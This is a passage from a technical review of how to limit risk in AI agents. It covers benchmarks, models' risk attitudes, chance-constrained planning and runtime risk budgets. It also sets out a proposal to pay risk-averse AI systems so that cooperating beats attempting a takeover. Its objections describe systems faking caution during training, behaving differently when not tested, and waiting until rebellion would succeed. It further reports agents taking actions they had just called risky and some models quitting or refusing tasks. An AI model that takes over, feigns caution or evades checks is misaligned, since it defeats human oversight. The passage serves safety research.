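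The models passed the knowledge test more than 98% of the time and the identification test 78% of the time on average. They passed the execution test only 13% of the time. The gap between identifying a risk and avoiding it was not clearly smaller in more capable models.

Part of the gap comes from how the tests were designed. The right answer in the first two was always "yes, this is risky", so a model that called everything risky would have had a perfect score. Agents had also already gone wrong in all 328 runs, so the 13% figure is weak evidence about ordinary work. Still, the same model often called an action risky when asked about it and then took that action.

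Adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised the average pass rate in the execution test from about 14% to about 45% across eight models. The effect varied widely, with DeepSeek-R1 rising from 16% to 69% and Llama-3.1-70B only from 5% to 17%. Tang and colleagues got better results by having a second copy of the model check each proposed action.

Instructions can also let the agent quit. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks in which the user's request left out something important. Telling the agents that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. A stronger instruction required them to quit if, for instance, they could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. It raised the score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Helpfulness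 would probably fall more on ordinary tasks, because the test tasks were set up to go wrong and the agents were already not very helpful on them.

Read literally, the stronger instruction demands zero risk, but the models differed widely in how they applied it:

| Model | Tasks it quit | Safety score before and after | Helpfulness before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
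| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

GPT-5 ended up almost as safe as Claude 4 Sonnet and nearly twice as helpful, and it quit only a sixth as often. The same instruction therefore set a different limit for each model, and the company would have had to test each model to find its limit.

Agents act unsafely much more often when there is no safe way to do what the user wants. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) stopped recorded runs at a risky decision, changed one feature of the situation, and had 20 models choose the next action. In one example, a user wants a computer shut down at midnight, and in the changed version that computer runs a monitor in an intensive care unit. A panel of language models, which the researchers had checked against human judgments, decided whether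 each action was safe. The most advanced models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases when a safe way to meet the request existed, and in 27% to 40% when none did. For general open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the rates were 12% to 22% and 58% to 83%.

This suggests that instructions should include what to do when the job can't be finished safely. The storage agent's violation clause, for example, requires it to ask about the remaining folders. But the results on oversight are worrying for agents that work alone. When Shang and colleagues removed a review step, so that actions took effect at once, 52.3% of the cases that had been safe became unsafe. A request to delete 50 folders may be harmless if a person has to confirm it first. The models often failed to adjust when that check was removed, as a careful agent would have to.

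### The attitude a model already has

A language model already has some attitude to risk before it is told to be careful. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models and 100 people steer a drone, rank patients by urgency and invest money. Participants first rated the danger and then chose how boldly to act, so the researchers could distinguish misjudging a danger from being willing to accept it. Five of the models kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. The models' attitudes covered a narrower range than people's.

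A model's general level of caution may therefore carry over from one job to another. How sharply its caution increased with the danger did not carry over in the same way. That increase matters more for a risk limit, because an agent that is cautious on average can still take too little care with the one folder that is probably live.

Mikaelson and colleagues measured how caution changes with the amount at stake. They offered models a coin flip that paid either 50% or 150% of an average amount, and looked for the sure payment that each model treated as equally good. The *risk premium* is the share of the average that the model would give up for certainty.

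| Model | Risk premium at $10 | Risk premium at $10 million | Sure payment worth as much as the $10 million gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | $7.6 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% | $8.5 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% | $8.5 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% | $9.2 million |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 8B | near 0% | near 0% | about $10 million |

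A company that tests an agent with small sums will therefore be misled about how it handles large ones. The more advanced models in this test became more cautious as the stakes rose. But every gamble had even odds, and the worst outcome was a smaller gain, so the results don't show how a model treats a 1-in-100,000 chance of a disaster.

Some models' caution also depended on who they were playing for. Kimi K3 would give up a coin flip worth 10 tokens on average for about 9.6 guaranteed tokens when it played for itself, and for 7.8 when it played for a person, so it was more careful for the person. GPT-5.6 Sol was equally careful in both cases.

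Newer OpenAI models are closer to risk-neutral than older ones, and less sensitive to wording. Mikaelson and colleagues think both changes happened because the models increasingly just calculate the expected value. That makes them predictable, but an operator who wants more caution than expected value implies has to ask for it. Anthropic's models are an exception. Opus 5 was more cautious, and the value it placed on the coin flip changed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the choices together or one at a time. Opus 5.5 refused very often.

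They found that small changes of wording shifted the models' choices considerably in realistic stories where a bad result simply meant less of something, such as less revenue. When the story included a specific consequence of a bad result, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank, the choices hardly moved, apparently because some models treated the threshold as a line they must not cross. There were only three matched cases of each type, but they suggest that an instruction like "if a live folder is lost, the payroll cannot run on Friday" may work better than "be careful with live folders".

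Developers can change a model's attitude to risk without meaning to. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng studied 50 models in *AI as Decision-Maker* (2025) and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics scores was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk, and the added caution persisted despite prompts meant to counter it. An operator may therefore find it hard to correct excessive caution through prompting.

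### Training an attitude to risk on purpose

Deliberate training may give more control than prompting. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) compared several ways of changing a model's attitude to risk, and further training worked best. Prompts moved the attitude in the intended direction but not by a controlled amount, and examples in the prompt had unstable effects.

The most detailed proposal for such training is Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill. It deals with a much larger danger than lost folders: an AI system that has developed goals its makers did not intend, and that might try to escape human control and seize resources to pursue them. The proposal is to make AI systems risk-averse about their own resources, such as money and computing power, and then pay them to cooperate. Its running example is the utility function

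> u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the system's wealth in dollars. Economists call this *constant absolute risk aversion* (CARA), and it ranks gambles in the same way as entropic risk at a scale of $100. The utility never exceeds 1, so wealth beyond a few hundred dollars adds almost nothing. A system with this utility values a coin flip for $100 at about $38 and would rather have a sure $40.

Suppose that such a system sees a 50% chance of taking over the world, which would bring it practically unlimited wealth, and that a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. People offer it a payment of x dollars to cooperate, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will keep their word. Rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5, because success is worth almost exactly 1. Cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). Cooperating is therefore better if

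> e^(−0.01x) < 1 − 0.5/0.51 = 1/51, which means x > 100 · ln 51 ≈ 393.

So an offer of about $394 is enough. If the system discounts future money at 10% a year, this equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. For a system that only maximised its expected wealth, the offer would have to be about 98% of everything it could seize.

The probabilities of payment and of a successful rebellion matter far more than the size of the prize. A payment of $82 would be enough if the system put the chance of payment at 90%, but no sum would be enough if it considered payment no more likely than a successful rebellion.

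A system can be too risk-averse. A much more risk-averse system would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. Less risk aversion makes cooperation more expensive. If the 0.01 in the formula were 10,000 times smaller, the payment needed would be $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which Forethought thinks could still be worth paying for a very capable system.

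A CARA agent makes the same choices however much it owns or expects to receive, so trainers can mark each choice as right or wrong without knowing its finances. It is also hard to argue out of its caution, because if it refuses each of a thousand independent, favourable gambles, it also refuses the whole set. Many other risk-averse agents would refuse one such gamble but accept all thousand, because the gains and losses would average out.

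An agent that is cautious about its own wages won't necessarily be cautious about other people's losses, such as a customer losing files. Forethought proposes designing the payments to produce the attitude the employer wants, as hedge funds do with traders who are cautious about their own money. For instance, a company could stop the storage agent's wages for a year after it destroys a live folder.

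### Objections to the proposal

The most serious doubt is whether the training would generalise. Trainers can offer a system a choice between $40 and a coin flip for $100, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. Forethought accepts that caution learned on small gambles might not carry over, but says developers can test for this, for example by training with prizes below $1,000 and testing with prizes up to $100,000. It also argues that CARA is a simple pattern to learn and that a rough version would do, since the system only has to prefer the payments it is offered to the takeover opportunities it actually gets.

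A system that recognises that it is being tested may choose differently when the opportunity is real. A system that already had ambitious goals could fake caution during training to keep them. Forethought hopes to train caution before such goals develop, and points to an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to make cautious choices from a single pass through 32 examples.

A second objection is that if developers can buy a system's cooperation for a few hundred dollars, so can criminals or other AI systems. Forethought replies that a CARA system cares much more about whether an offer is credible than about its size. If it sees a 51% chance that its developer will pay $394 and at most a 50% chance that a stranger will pay, it stays with the developer even if the stranger offers the whole universe. This is a good defence against extravagant promises, but it only works if the system trusts the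 developer more than the stranger. Forethought expects developers and users to make fake offers to AI systems, which would make the systems trust real offers less. An outsider who did win a system's trust could also buy its cooperation cheaply.

The payments might also only delay a rebellion. As a system becomes more capable, its chance of success may rise above its chance of payment, after which it would rather rebel. By waiting, it would have avoided the early attempts that people could have defeated. Forethought concedes that payment would not restrain a system that is nearly certain to win. It hopes that weaker systems would first reveal their true goals and do research that helps people make the stronger ones safe, but the delay is valuable only if that work succeeds in time.

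A very cautious system that cares about human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good, because it slightly raises the chance of a terrible outcome. Forethought argues that paying the system would help in many such cases, because the system could use the money to soften a catastrophe, but admits that this doesn't fully solve the problem. It therefore advises against combining CARA with a goal such as maximising welfare without constraints, and considers CARA better suited to systems whose main aim is to follow instructions within rules.

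### How far the training has worked

Thornley also co-authored two experiments on whether developers can train models to have this attitude. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then tested it on hypothetical prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The options included "cooperate", which gave a higher chance of a moderate payoff, and "rebel", which gave a lower chance of an enormous one.

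| Method | "Cooperate" choices at the highest stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | about 2% |
| Training on worked answers | about 70% |
| The same, with some questions in which several options are equally good | about 70% |
| Training on pairs of a better and a worse answer | 52% |
| Steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

That is a large effect for such simple training, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in other small models. As they acknowledge, it is still far from a safeguard. A system with an independent 30% chance of choosing wrongly each time would have only about a 3% chance of getting through ten opportunities to rebel without taking any.

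Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to score answers instead of giving them. It rated cautious reasoning above reckless or overcautious reasoning in 99.6% of comparisons. Comparing two answers is easier than producing one, but the difference in performance resembles the gap Tang and colleagues found between judging an action and choosing it.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to make risk aversion part of a model's character. They wrote short first-person "constitutions" that included the CARA formula and statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". One copy of the model, the teacher, had the constitution in its prompt. A second copy, the student, answered open-ended questions about decisions without seeing the constitution. Training adjusted the student until the probabilities it gave to the words in its answers roughly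 matched the teacher's. The questions covered subjects such as personal finance and research budgets, but none were two-option gambles with stated probabilities like those in the benchmark.

Dhoot and colleagues tested two Qwen models and two Gemma models, and all four became cautious when the constitution was in the prompt. After training, the Gemma students nearly matched their teachers without the constitution in the prompt, while the Qwen students on average improved much less. The amount of training mattered most. The Gemma models barely changed over about the first two million tokens (pieces of text) and then improved quickly. For all four models, describing what the model is like ("I am risk-averse") worked better than giving it procedures to follow, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

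Dhoot and colleagues compared their students with models trained directly on gambles, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. They changed the form of the questions, for example by hiding the choice inside a larger piece of work or by having the model act through a software tool. Averaged over four such changes, the best Qwen students made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, against 46% to 57% for models trained on the gambles. On the Gemma models, though, training on the gambles worked as well or better. The models trained on gambles looked cautious on familiar questions, but when they had to divide a budget freely, with no list of options, they often reused the format of their training answers and put the entire budget on the risky option.

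The character training had faults too. The larger Gemma student answered without calculating, and it was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right *degree* of caution. All four models also became more likely to prefer a small reward now to a larger one later, which was not a goal of the training. In an agent, this impatience could cancel out some of the caution, for instance if the agent deleted a folder at once instead of waiting a day for the owner to reply.

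## Building the limit into planning and training

Prompts and character training make a language model more or less cautious overall, but neither enforces a numerical limit on risk. If an agent finds its policy by optimisation, its developers can add the limit as a constraint, which rules out any policy that exceeds it. They then need a way to estimate the probability of a violation under each policy, such as a model of the task, a simulator or many trial runs.

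### The chance-constrained decision process

The standard formulation adds a chance constraint to a Markov decision process. At each step t, the agent is in state sₜ, takes action aₜ, earns a reward r and incurs a cost c, which is the loss at that step. The problem is to

> maximise E[ Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ) ] over all policies,
> subject to P( Σ γᵗ · c(sₜ, aₜ) > d ) ≤ δ.

Here d is the limit on a run's total loss, and δ is the permitted probability of exceeding it. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 give later steps less weight. For the storage agent, c could be the value of the data that each deletion destroys, with d = $5,000. Setting c to 1 for every deletion of a live folder and d to 0 limits the chance of deleting even one live folder.

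Discounting losses is risky. At γ = 0.99, a $5,000 loss at step 500 counts as only about $33. Setting γ = 1 avoids this in tasks with a definite end.

A limit on the *average* total loss is much easier to handle than a limit on the probability that the total exceeds d, because the average total is the sum of the average losses at each step. The probability can't be split up by step in this way, because whether a $1,000 loss at step 40 causes a violation depends on what the agent loses in all the other steps. Penalizing the agent for violations and letting it see how much of its allowance is left make the problem manageable.

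### Putting a price on violations

The Lagrangian method moves the constraint into the objective. The agent maximises

> expected reward − λ · (P(violation) − δ),

where λ is a price. The training program raises λ while violations are too frequent and lowers it while they are rarer than the limit requires.

Suppose the storage agent can choose between two plans under a limit of 1%. The careful plan saves $10,000 with a 0.2% chance of a violation, and the fast plan saves $18,000 with a 2.2% chance. Leaving out the term λδ, which is the same for both, the careful plan scores 10,000 − 0.002λ and the fast plan scores 18,000 − 0.022λ. The scores are equal at λ = $400,000. If λ is lower, the agent always picks the fast plan and breaks the limit. If λ is higher, it always picks the careful plan and leaves four-fifths of the allowed risk unused.

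A mixed policy, which chooses between the plans at random, can use the whole risk allowance. If the agent picks the fast plan with probability q, its risk is 0.2% + q × 2%, which equals 1% at q = 40%. The average saving is then $13,200, the most these two plans can achieve within the 1% limit. At a price of $400,000, both plans score $9,200 (the saving minus the price times the risk), so any mixture with a risk of at most 1% saves at most $9,200 + 0.01 × $400,000 = $13,200.

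The price adjustments lead to the same mixture. Suppose the price changes by $10,000 for each percentage point the risk is above or below the limit. It rises by $12,000 after each round with the fast plan and falls by $8,000 after each round with the careful one. Once it reaches about $400,000, it fluctuates around that value, and the agent uses the fast plan in about 40% of rounds. But the policy in any one round is a single plan, so a developer who keeps the last policy may deploy the fast one, with its 2.2% risk. People whose data is at stake may not accept the mixture either, since their risk is 2.2% whenever the random draw selects the fast plan.

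### Letting the agent see what is left

Suppose an agent may lose at most $1,000 worth of data and has two batches of folders left to delete, each with an independent 10% chance of causing a $1,000 loss. If it has lost nothing so far, deleting both batches exceeds the limit only if both cause losses, which has a 1% chance. If it has already lost $1,000, one more loss exceeds the limit, and the chance of at least one is 19%. The agent can't tell these situations apart if its state lists only the remaining folders.

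The remedy is to add the remaining allowance b to the state. The violation probability q then follows from a backward calculation: its value now is the average of its values after the next step, each with the allowance that would then be left. With one batch to go, q is 0 if b is $1,000 and 10% if b is zero. With two batches to go,

> q(b = $1,000) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10% = 1%,
> q(b = $0) = 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 100% = 19%.

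An agent that can see b also has better policies available. It can delete the first batch and go on to the second only if nothing was lost. It never exceeds the allowance this way, and it gives up the second batch in only one run out of ten. However, tracking b makes the problem larger. With three separate limits and ten levels of allowance for each, the number of states is multiplied by 1,000.

Large problems therefore need approximations. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to estimate the probability of failure from the agent's current beliefs about a state it cannot fully see. Before each action, the agent simulates possible futures and rules out actions whose estimated failure probability is above a threshold. With a fixed threshold, the agent failed in 66% of runs of a navigation task with a 1% target, and in 69% of runs of a task about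 storing carbon dioxide underground with a 5% target. Moss and colleagues therefore let the threshold rise when the estimates exceeded it and fall otherwise, while always leaving at least one action available, and the failure rates dropped to 1% and 5%. On the navigation task, the method also achieved a better combination of safety and reward than a similar planner with hand-set penalties for failure. However, each rate comes from only 100 runs, and one failure in 100 runs shows only that the risk is below about 4.7%.

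### How much data a learned limit needs

The backward calculation requires the probability of each next state, which a learning agent has to estimate. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* describes a cautious way to do this. For every state and action, the learner samples next states and forms the set of all probabilities that fit the samples reasonably well. At each step of the calculation it uses the least favourable member of that set, which gives an upper bound on the violation probability. The same sets work for every policy, so the learner doesn't have to collect new data for each one.

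Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of samples this takes is

> (states × actions) × ( H³/ε² + H/ρ² ).

H is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter. The reward may be up to ε below that of the best policy whose violation probability is at least ρ below the limit. The paper also proves a lower bound of the same form, so in the worst case no learner that samples in this way can use substantially less data. Halving the margin ρ quadruples the second term. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, H = 100 and a margin of half a percentage point, that term is 40 billion before multiplying by the constant.

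If ε is a fixed share of the largest possible reward, which is about H, both terms in the formula grow in proportion to H. Meeting the chance constraint then takes no more data, in order of magnitude, than learning to earn a good reward with similar accuracy. The computation may still be hard, because the proof assumes a solver that can find the best policy among those that pass the check.

The method's main test was a simulated power grid with a battery, where the chance of too much overload on the lines had to stay below 15%. With 5,000 samples for each state and action, the method found the best policy in all 60 trials. The rival method limited the average overload to 15% of the permitted total. That limit also guarantees the chance constraint, because a nonnegative loss that exceeds d with probability δ must average more than δd. The rival method returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples.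 With perfect knowledge of the grid, it found one whose reward was only about 0.2% lower than the first method's.

### Dividing a joint limit among steps

A planner can also split a joint limit into an allowance for each step. By the union bound, the joint limit holds if the allowances add up to no more than δ. An even split is simple but usually wasteful.

Suppose an agent has to move a database in three steps, with a joint limit of 0.9% on the risk of corrupting the data. Copying the data has a risk of 0.1% and needs no checks. The risk is 1.2% divided by the hours of checking for converting the records, and 4.8% divided by the hours of checking for switching to the new system. An even split allows 0.3% per step, which requires 4 hours of checks for the conversion and 16 for the switch.

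Copying uses only a third of its allowance. *Iterative Risk Allocation* (Ayton and Levine, 2016) explains a method from Ono and Williams (2008) for moving unused allowance to other steps. The planner solves the problem with the current allowances, takes back part of what any step left unused, shares it equally among the steps that used their full allowance, and solves the problem again. In the table, it takes back half of the unused allowance each time.

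| Round | Copying | Converting | Switching | Hours of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 20 |
| After one transfer | 0.2% | 0.35% | 0.35% | 17.1 |
| After two transfers | 0.15% | 0.375% | 0.375% | 16 |
| After many transfers | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 15 |
| Best split | 0.1% | 0.267% | 0.533% | 13.5 |

The method stops at 15 hours because every step now uses its whole allowance, but the last row shows a better split. When converting and switching are each allowed 0.4% risk, moving 0.01 percentage points from converting to switching adds about 0.08 hours of checks to converting and saves about 0.3 hours in switching. Such transfers keep reducing the total time until a little more risk would save the same time in either step, about 17 hours per percentage point. This rate is the Lagrange multiplier again, this time measured in hours.

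Robot planners use the method because fixed allowances turn a problem involving chance into a deterministic one. If a car's position varies around its planned path according to a normal distribution, an allowance of 0.1% means keeping the path at least 3.1 standard deviations from the wall, and an allowance of 1% means at least 2.3. Ayton and Levine give the example of a racing car that takes most of its risk at a corner, where cutting close saves the most time, and stays far from the walls elsewhere.

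### Sharing a limit among several agents

The same idea applies when a job could pass through any of several chains of agents. Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, define a chain's loss as the largest loss of any agent in it. Their algorithm builds the chains one agent at a time, tries different ways of dividing the risk budget, and keeps the division with the lowest value at risk. This avoids testing every chain separately, which soon becomes impossible as the number of chains grows.

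The tests used simulated navigation and object-handling tasks, with agents trained by reinforcement learning. The algorithm found the same best chain as an exhaustive search every time, and its estimates were off by no more than a couple of percentage points. In one task with eight agents and a total risk budget of 10%, the agents' shares ranged from zero to 2.3%. For the agent with a share of zero, the algorithm counted the worst loss in any sampled run.

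The proven guarantee is much weaker than the experimental results. A graph with nine points is enough for one chain of eight agents. For a graph of that size, with 10,000 sampled runs and 100 budget levels, the theorem's formula allows an error of about 26 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the guaranteed limit is about 36% rather than 10%. Reducing the error to one percentage point would take about 7 million runs. The estimates also rely on the union bound, which makes them too pessimistic when the agents' losses are strongly related.

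### Learning from the worst runs

When an agent learns from sampled runs, a CVaR objective uses only the worst runs to update its behavior. The training program has the agent carry out N runs, sorts them by loss, and estimates the VaR as the loss at the edge of the worst fraction α. For each run beyond that edge, it makes the agent's actions in that run less likely, in proportion to how far the loss exceeds the VaR. With α = 1%, the agent has to carry out 1,000 runs to get 10 that it can learn from.

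Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, measure an estimate's relative error by dividing its variance by the square of the true value. For CVaR, this ratio scales as 1/(αN), where N is the number of runs, so lowering α from 10% to 0.1% takes 100 times as many runs for the same relative accuracy. For counting violations directly, the ratio is 1/(pN), where p is the current chance of a violation. As the agent becomes safer and p falls, the same number of runs therefore gives a less accurate estimate of p relative to its size.

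Their alternative, called Canary, uses the average loss μ and the standard deviation σ, to which every run contributes. Cantelli's inequality states that, for any distribution and any x above zero,

> P(L ≥ μ + x) ≤ σ² / (σ² + x²).

To keep the probability of exceeding a loss d at or below δ, it is therefore enough that

> d − μ ≥ σ · √(1/δ − 1).

For δ = 2%, the average has to be 7 standard deviations below d. Assuming a normal distribution would reduce this to about 2, but that assumption can be badly wrong. Under it, the chance of a violation for a simulated walking robot would have been about one in a billion, but the measured rate was 0.2%.

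Tangri and Calliess compared the methods in three simulations with a limit of 2%, training each 30 times. Each cell gives the violation rate, then the reward.

| Method | Walking robot | Navigation among hazards | Icy grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2%, 81 | 1.1%, 4.0 | 1.6%, 0.67 |
| CVaR limit | 3.8%, 123 | 1.5%, 6.4 | 2.0%, 0.93 |
| Limit on counted violations | 3.0%, 203 | 6.0%, 12.1 | 4.1%, 0.96 |
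| No limit | 69.4%, 1,321 | 51.2%, 69.0 | 30.8%, 1.00 |

A policy that met the CVaR limit could not have exceeded 2%, so the 3.8% shows how far training can miss the constraint. Canary stayed within 2% in all 30 training runs for the robot and in 87% of runs for the other tasks. It gave up a good deal of reward, partly because the inequality must hold for distributions far worse than the real one.

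Canary also needs a loss that is above zero in most runs, such as a robot's battery use. A storage agent loses nothing in nearly every run, so the average and the standard deviation depend on the same few accidents as the CVaR, and Canary no longer has an advantage.

Another remedy is to look for bad outcomes deliberately. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second language model to produce the outputs the first should avoid, then train the first to produce them less often. In a small test, they limited replies to two tokens so they could calculate the exact probability of an offensive one. Ordinary training lowered this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all, because offensive replies no longer turned up in the samples. With the second model, the probability kept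 falling, and the average reward was nearly the same. Each training step takes about twice as much computing.

### Limits in language-model training

Developers often fine-tune a language model, which means training it further for a particular job, and this can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) puts a chance constraint on that damage. Of 5,000 example safe replies, at most 5% may become more than about 10% less likely than before, measured as a rise of more than 0.1 in the negative logarithm of the reply's probability.

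The training program can't use a count of such examples to work out which way to adjust the model, so the method replaces the count with a smooth upper bound. With the paper's settings, the bound requires average damage of at most 0.005, counting improvements as zero so that they can't offset damage elsewhere. This requirement is stricter than the chance constraint. It also matches the formula for CVaR with the reserve set to zero, so it keeps the average damage in the worst 5% of examples at or below 0.1. At each training step, the program checks whether the planned change would push the model towards the limit too fast, and if so makes the smallest correction that prevents it.

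In the main test, half of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful requests with harmful answers. A separate classifier then judged the models' replies to 700 new harmful requests. The table shows the results when the other half of the examples taught school mathematics.

| Model | Harmful replies: before, plain fine-tuning, with the constraint | Correct maths answers: before, plain fine-tuning, with the constraint |
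|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 35%, 64%, 36% | 17%, 63%, 27% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55%, 68%, 55% | 25%, 30%, 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79%, 89%, 79% | 18%, 36%, 27% |

The constraint kept harmful replies close to their starting level, but it removed most of the smaller Qwen model's gain in mathematics. On two easier tasks, sorting film reviews and news articles, the constrained models reached 90% to 99% accuracy with no rise in harmful replies. However, the limit is relative to the starting model. Llama gave harmful replies to 79% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning began, and it could stay at that level and still meet the limit. The preparatory safety training had itself raised the rate of harmful replies, from 55% for Llama and from 43% for the larger Qwen model.

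Researchers have used CVaR as a training objective for language models. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model to improve its worst replies at one fixed α. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that takes α as an input, so a user can choose the level of caution for each request. A scoring model rated the replies for harmlessness, with higher scores for safer replies. Averaged over the worst 20% of replies, the untrained model scored −2.83, and stating the risk level in its prompt raised this only to 0.98. The adjustable model scored 8.54, almost matching the 8.58 of a model trained specifically for that level.

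The main experiments used a very small model (70 million parameters) and trained it on values of α from 10% to 90%. A company that worries about one reply in 10,000 would need far more samples per request. The scores also came from the same kind of model that guided the training. An independent language-model judge chose the specially trained model in 56% of comparisons at the 20% level. Because CVaR is an objective here, the training improves the worst replies as much as it can but doesn't guarantee that they are good enough.

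### What the guarantees cover

A planner that knows the true probabilities can guarantee the limit exactly. When the probabilities are estimated, the certificates method guarantees the limit at a chosen confidence level, but only for the process that produced the samples. Most other training methods guarantee less. Tangri and Calliess prove a bound on how far one update can overshoot Canary's constraint, but the bound leaves out errors in the estimated losses. Entesari and Fazlyab's correction keeps the model within the limit only if the program calculates the constraint and its slope exactly, and in practice the program estimates them from small random batches. Even an exact result would cover only the 5,000 chosen replies and not what the model writes later.

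A developer can make up for a weak training guarantee with a separate test. The certificates paper also includes a method that trains a policy by trial and error, tests it on fresh runs, and returns "unresolved" instead of the policy if it fails. For a limit of 1%, a margin of half a percentage point and 95% confidence, the method's formula requires about 295,000 fresh runs, of which at most 0.75% may contain a violation. The rule of three needs only 300 runs without a violation for the same limit, but it would reject most policies with a true risk of 0.5%, which the larger test reliably accepts.

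All these guarantees apply only to the model, simulator or data used in training. Optimisation can worsen the effects of a mismatch with the real system, because it favours policies whose risk the model underestimates. For instance, if the storage simulator leaves out linked folders, a policy can meet a 1% limit in simulation and still delete every linked folder on the real system.

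## Checking each action against the limit while the agent works

A developer can also leave the agent's policy as it is and put a separate program between the agent and the system it works on. The program receives each action before it takes effect and lets it through or holds it back. This works even if the operator can't retrain the model, and the check can use facts that no simulator contained, such as which files are in a folder. Most such programs apply yes-or-no rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of this work, argues for limits on the probability of a violation instead, but only one of the studies it included used such limits.

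### A running account of risk

A check with a risk budget repeats the same cycle for every action:

1. Describe the state: what the user asked for, what the agent has done and seen so far, and how much of the budget it has used.
2. Estimate the risk of the proposed action in that state.
3. Compare the estimate with what remains of the budget.
4. Allow the action and subtract its risk, ask the agent for a safer action, or stop the run.

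Suppose the storage agent has a risk budget of 1% for one clean-up and proposes to delete the 500 folders that nobody has opened for three years. The estimated risk is 0.5%, so the check allows the deletion and 0.5% remains. The agent then proposes to delete a folder that nobody has opened for six months, at a risk of 1%. This exceeds the remaining budget, so the check blocks the deletion, and the agent can ask the folder's owner instead.

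*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proves that an account of this kind keeps a single agent within its budget. For each action, let c be the true cost and u an upper estimate of it. The check allows the action only if u fits into the remaining budget, and then subtracts u. If no estimate is too low, then

> sum of all c ≤ sum of all u ≤ starting budget.

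If all the estimates hold together with probability 1 − δ, the conclusion also holds with that probability. When the amount subtracted from the budget for each action is its probability of causing a violation, the union bound makes the starting budget a limit on the probability of any violation during the whole run, whether or not the failures are independent. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) extends this kind of accounting to many agents that share one budget.

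Upper estimates that hold are hard to find. Error rates from recorded runs may not apply once the check is in place, because the agent's later actions then depend on what the check let through. Ordinary conformal methods require the new actions to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, and they no longer are. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) addresses this by updating the evidence for each candidate threshold after every answer, so that its error limit holds throughout a deployment. The method suits models whose answers someone can verify, but a company may take a year to discover that its agent deleted a live folder. *CENTRY* (2026) derives a guarantee for a whole run from estimated violation probabilities, but acknowledges that real deployments do not automatically meet its assumptions, one of which is that the estimates are accurate.

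Asking the agent for another action after the check rejects one can also weaken the check. Suppose the check misses 4% of dangerous actions, independently each time. If the agent proposes one dangerous action and then three dangerous alternatives, the chance that one gets through is about 15%.

### A budget of risk scores

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* carries out this cycle with a score instead of a probability. A set of rules searches the tool's name and inputs for words such as "delete" or "payment", for personal data, and for addresses outside the company. The rules place the action in one of four classes, with base scores of 0.5, 2, 6 and 12, and multiply the base score by factors such as 0.8 for reading data and 2.2 for an irreversible action. A language model then rates the action in its context, and the system combines the two results into the score for that step.

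Under the rules alone, each use of a tool named "delete folder" would typically take 6 × 2.2 = 13.2 from the budget. The main tests used a budget of 20 per run, so the storage agent could delete one folder but not a second. The deduction would be the same whether the folder had a 1-in-100 or a 1-in-100,000 chance of being live.

An action can have several possible results, so the system generates 200 sample outputs for it and scores each one, with higher scores being worse. It then takes a weighted average of roughly the worst 5%, giving more weight to higher scores. This spectral risk measure is almost the same as CVaR because the weights differ by only about 5% within the tail. Suppose 195 samples score 1 and five score 40. The plain average is about 2, but the tail measure is about 19. With 15 left in the budget, the system would reject this action, while a check on the plain average would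 allow it.

If the tail measure fits within the remaining risk budget, the system allows the action and subtracts the action's risk from the budget. Otherwise, it blocks the action and has the agent choose another. After a few failed attempts, for example three, it gives a fixed safe reply and ends the run.

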